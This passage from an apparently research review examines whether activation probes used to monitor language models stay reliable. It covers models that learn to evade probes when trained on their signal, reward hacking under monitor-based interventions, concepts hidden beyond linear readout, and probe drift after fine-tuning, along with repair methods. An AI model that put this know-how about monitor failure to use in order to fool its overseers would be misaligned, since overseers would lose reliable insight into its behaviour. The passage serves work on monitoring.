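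The probes for false claims needed a threshold. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. The paper gives no matching figures for the original model, so it is unclear whether training made these probes worse. The reward did not use them, but they determined which claims the model practised correcting, so they were not fully held out from training.

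Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the task was easier than evading the probe, though they accept that longer training might change that. The pressure on the signal also matters. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that monitors that revealed more information during reinforcement learning suppressed cheating better, but models also evaded them more often.

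Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared several of these approaches. When no gradient passed through the probe's score, the original probe remained largely reliable. When the gradient did pass through, the probe became much less reliable, even in runs where training had stopped the model from cheating on its tasks. A refit linear probe could still detect the cheating. They also reran Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment with a reward from a frozen copy instead of the updated probes. The resulting models were less harmful at the same level of ability, and easier to monitor. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, as do Prasad and colleagues, so an independent replication would be useful.

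A probe can stop detecting a concept for three reasons. The concept may have moved to another direction, where a refit probe will find it. It may have disappeared from the layer. Or it may remain in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for harmless answers and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for harmful ones, all equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), and no weighted sum separates them. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmless answer and −1 for every harmful one, so a probe that multiplies them is always right. Fel and colleagues found information hidden this way in image models after removing a concept's direction. A failed linear refit therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the concept.

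### Probes that go stale without any pressure

Suppose a developer filters her data with a probe, fine-tunes a model on the filtered data, and finds that the probe's AUC has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90. She can't conclude that the filtering caused the drop, because ordinary fine-tuning often lowers AUC by as much.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Duan trained the probes, then kept them fixed while updating the models in 12 ways that did not use the probes. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and left the AUC below 0.70 in about one case in seven.

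| What the probe detects | Cases where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe prompts among safe lookalikes | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

AUC again understates the damage. For harmful prompts, the typical loss in AUC was slight, but at a strict threshold the probe caught 10 percentage points fewer of them.

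Duan's most stable probe distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, and it reads the prompt before the model answers. Although Duan calls it a refusal-compliance monitor, it differs from the compliance directions that curators use. In a smaller check on 12 cases, probes that read responses lost 0.08 in AUC, compared with 0.03 for probes that read prompts. Monitors of what a model does may therefore be less stable than the main figures suggest.

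Most of the information the old probes missed was still in the activations but had moved. Refitting the probes typically recovered 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. For example, if fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). A probe that reads only the first number gives 2 before and −1 after, and rotating the activations back restores the 2. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this method recovered at least half of the loss or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

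This avoids the main weakness of refitting, so it would be worth trying after training on a probe's signal. It could probably undo a general shift like the one that made Libon and colleagues' fixed probes fail. But if training changed only how the model represents its bad behaviour, ordinary prompts would show little of that change, and the map would not correct it.

Other studies also found that probes became less accurate after further training. *NeuroFilter* (2026) trained probes to detect attempts to extract private information from Qwen 2.5 7B. At most layers, the probes were less accurate on the instruction-tuned version of the model, though they remained accurate at several later layers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps when a model simply continued training. Correcting for rotation reversed about half of the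 drift.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a probe whose scores shifted past its threshold after training. The probe detects whether the answer to a reasoning problem can be derived, with positive scores meaning yes, and it was 99% accurate on the original model. After ordinary reinforcement learning in ten runs, average scores were +2 to +13 for problems with no derivable answer and +22 to +27 for those with one. The AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but the original cutoff of zero now misclassified many of the underivable problems.

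A probe's AUC can also fall because fine-tuning has changed what the model believes. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents, then used older truth probes to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 for Qwen3 14B, but only to 0.82 for Llama 3.3 70B. When questioned, the fine-tuned Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore correctly reflect the model's false beliefs.

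To isolate the effect of filtering, a developer would need a second model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the probe did much worse on the filtered model than on the second, the filtering would be the likely cause. The two models should also show the behaviour about equally often, because a rarer behaviour leaves fewer examples to test on.

The training method would have to be the same as well. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to uncover the quirks with several tools for reading activations, though not probes. The tools' success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk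 to quirk.

Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the large preference dataset from the model's original training. They were also hard to find when the model had learned them from another model's answers. One tool's success rate averaged 16% for quirks learned from another model and 41% for the others. Unwanted behaviour in a real preference dataset is more like the mixed-in quirks than those taught by narrow fine-tuning. A monitor that works on a model deliberately trained to be evil could therefore do worse on a model that learned unwanted behaviour from scattered preference pairs, even if nobody had used the monitor to choose the data.
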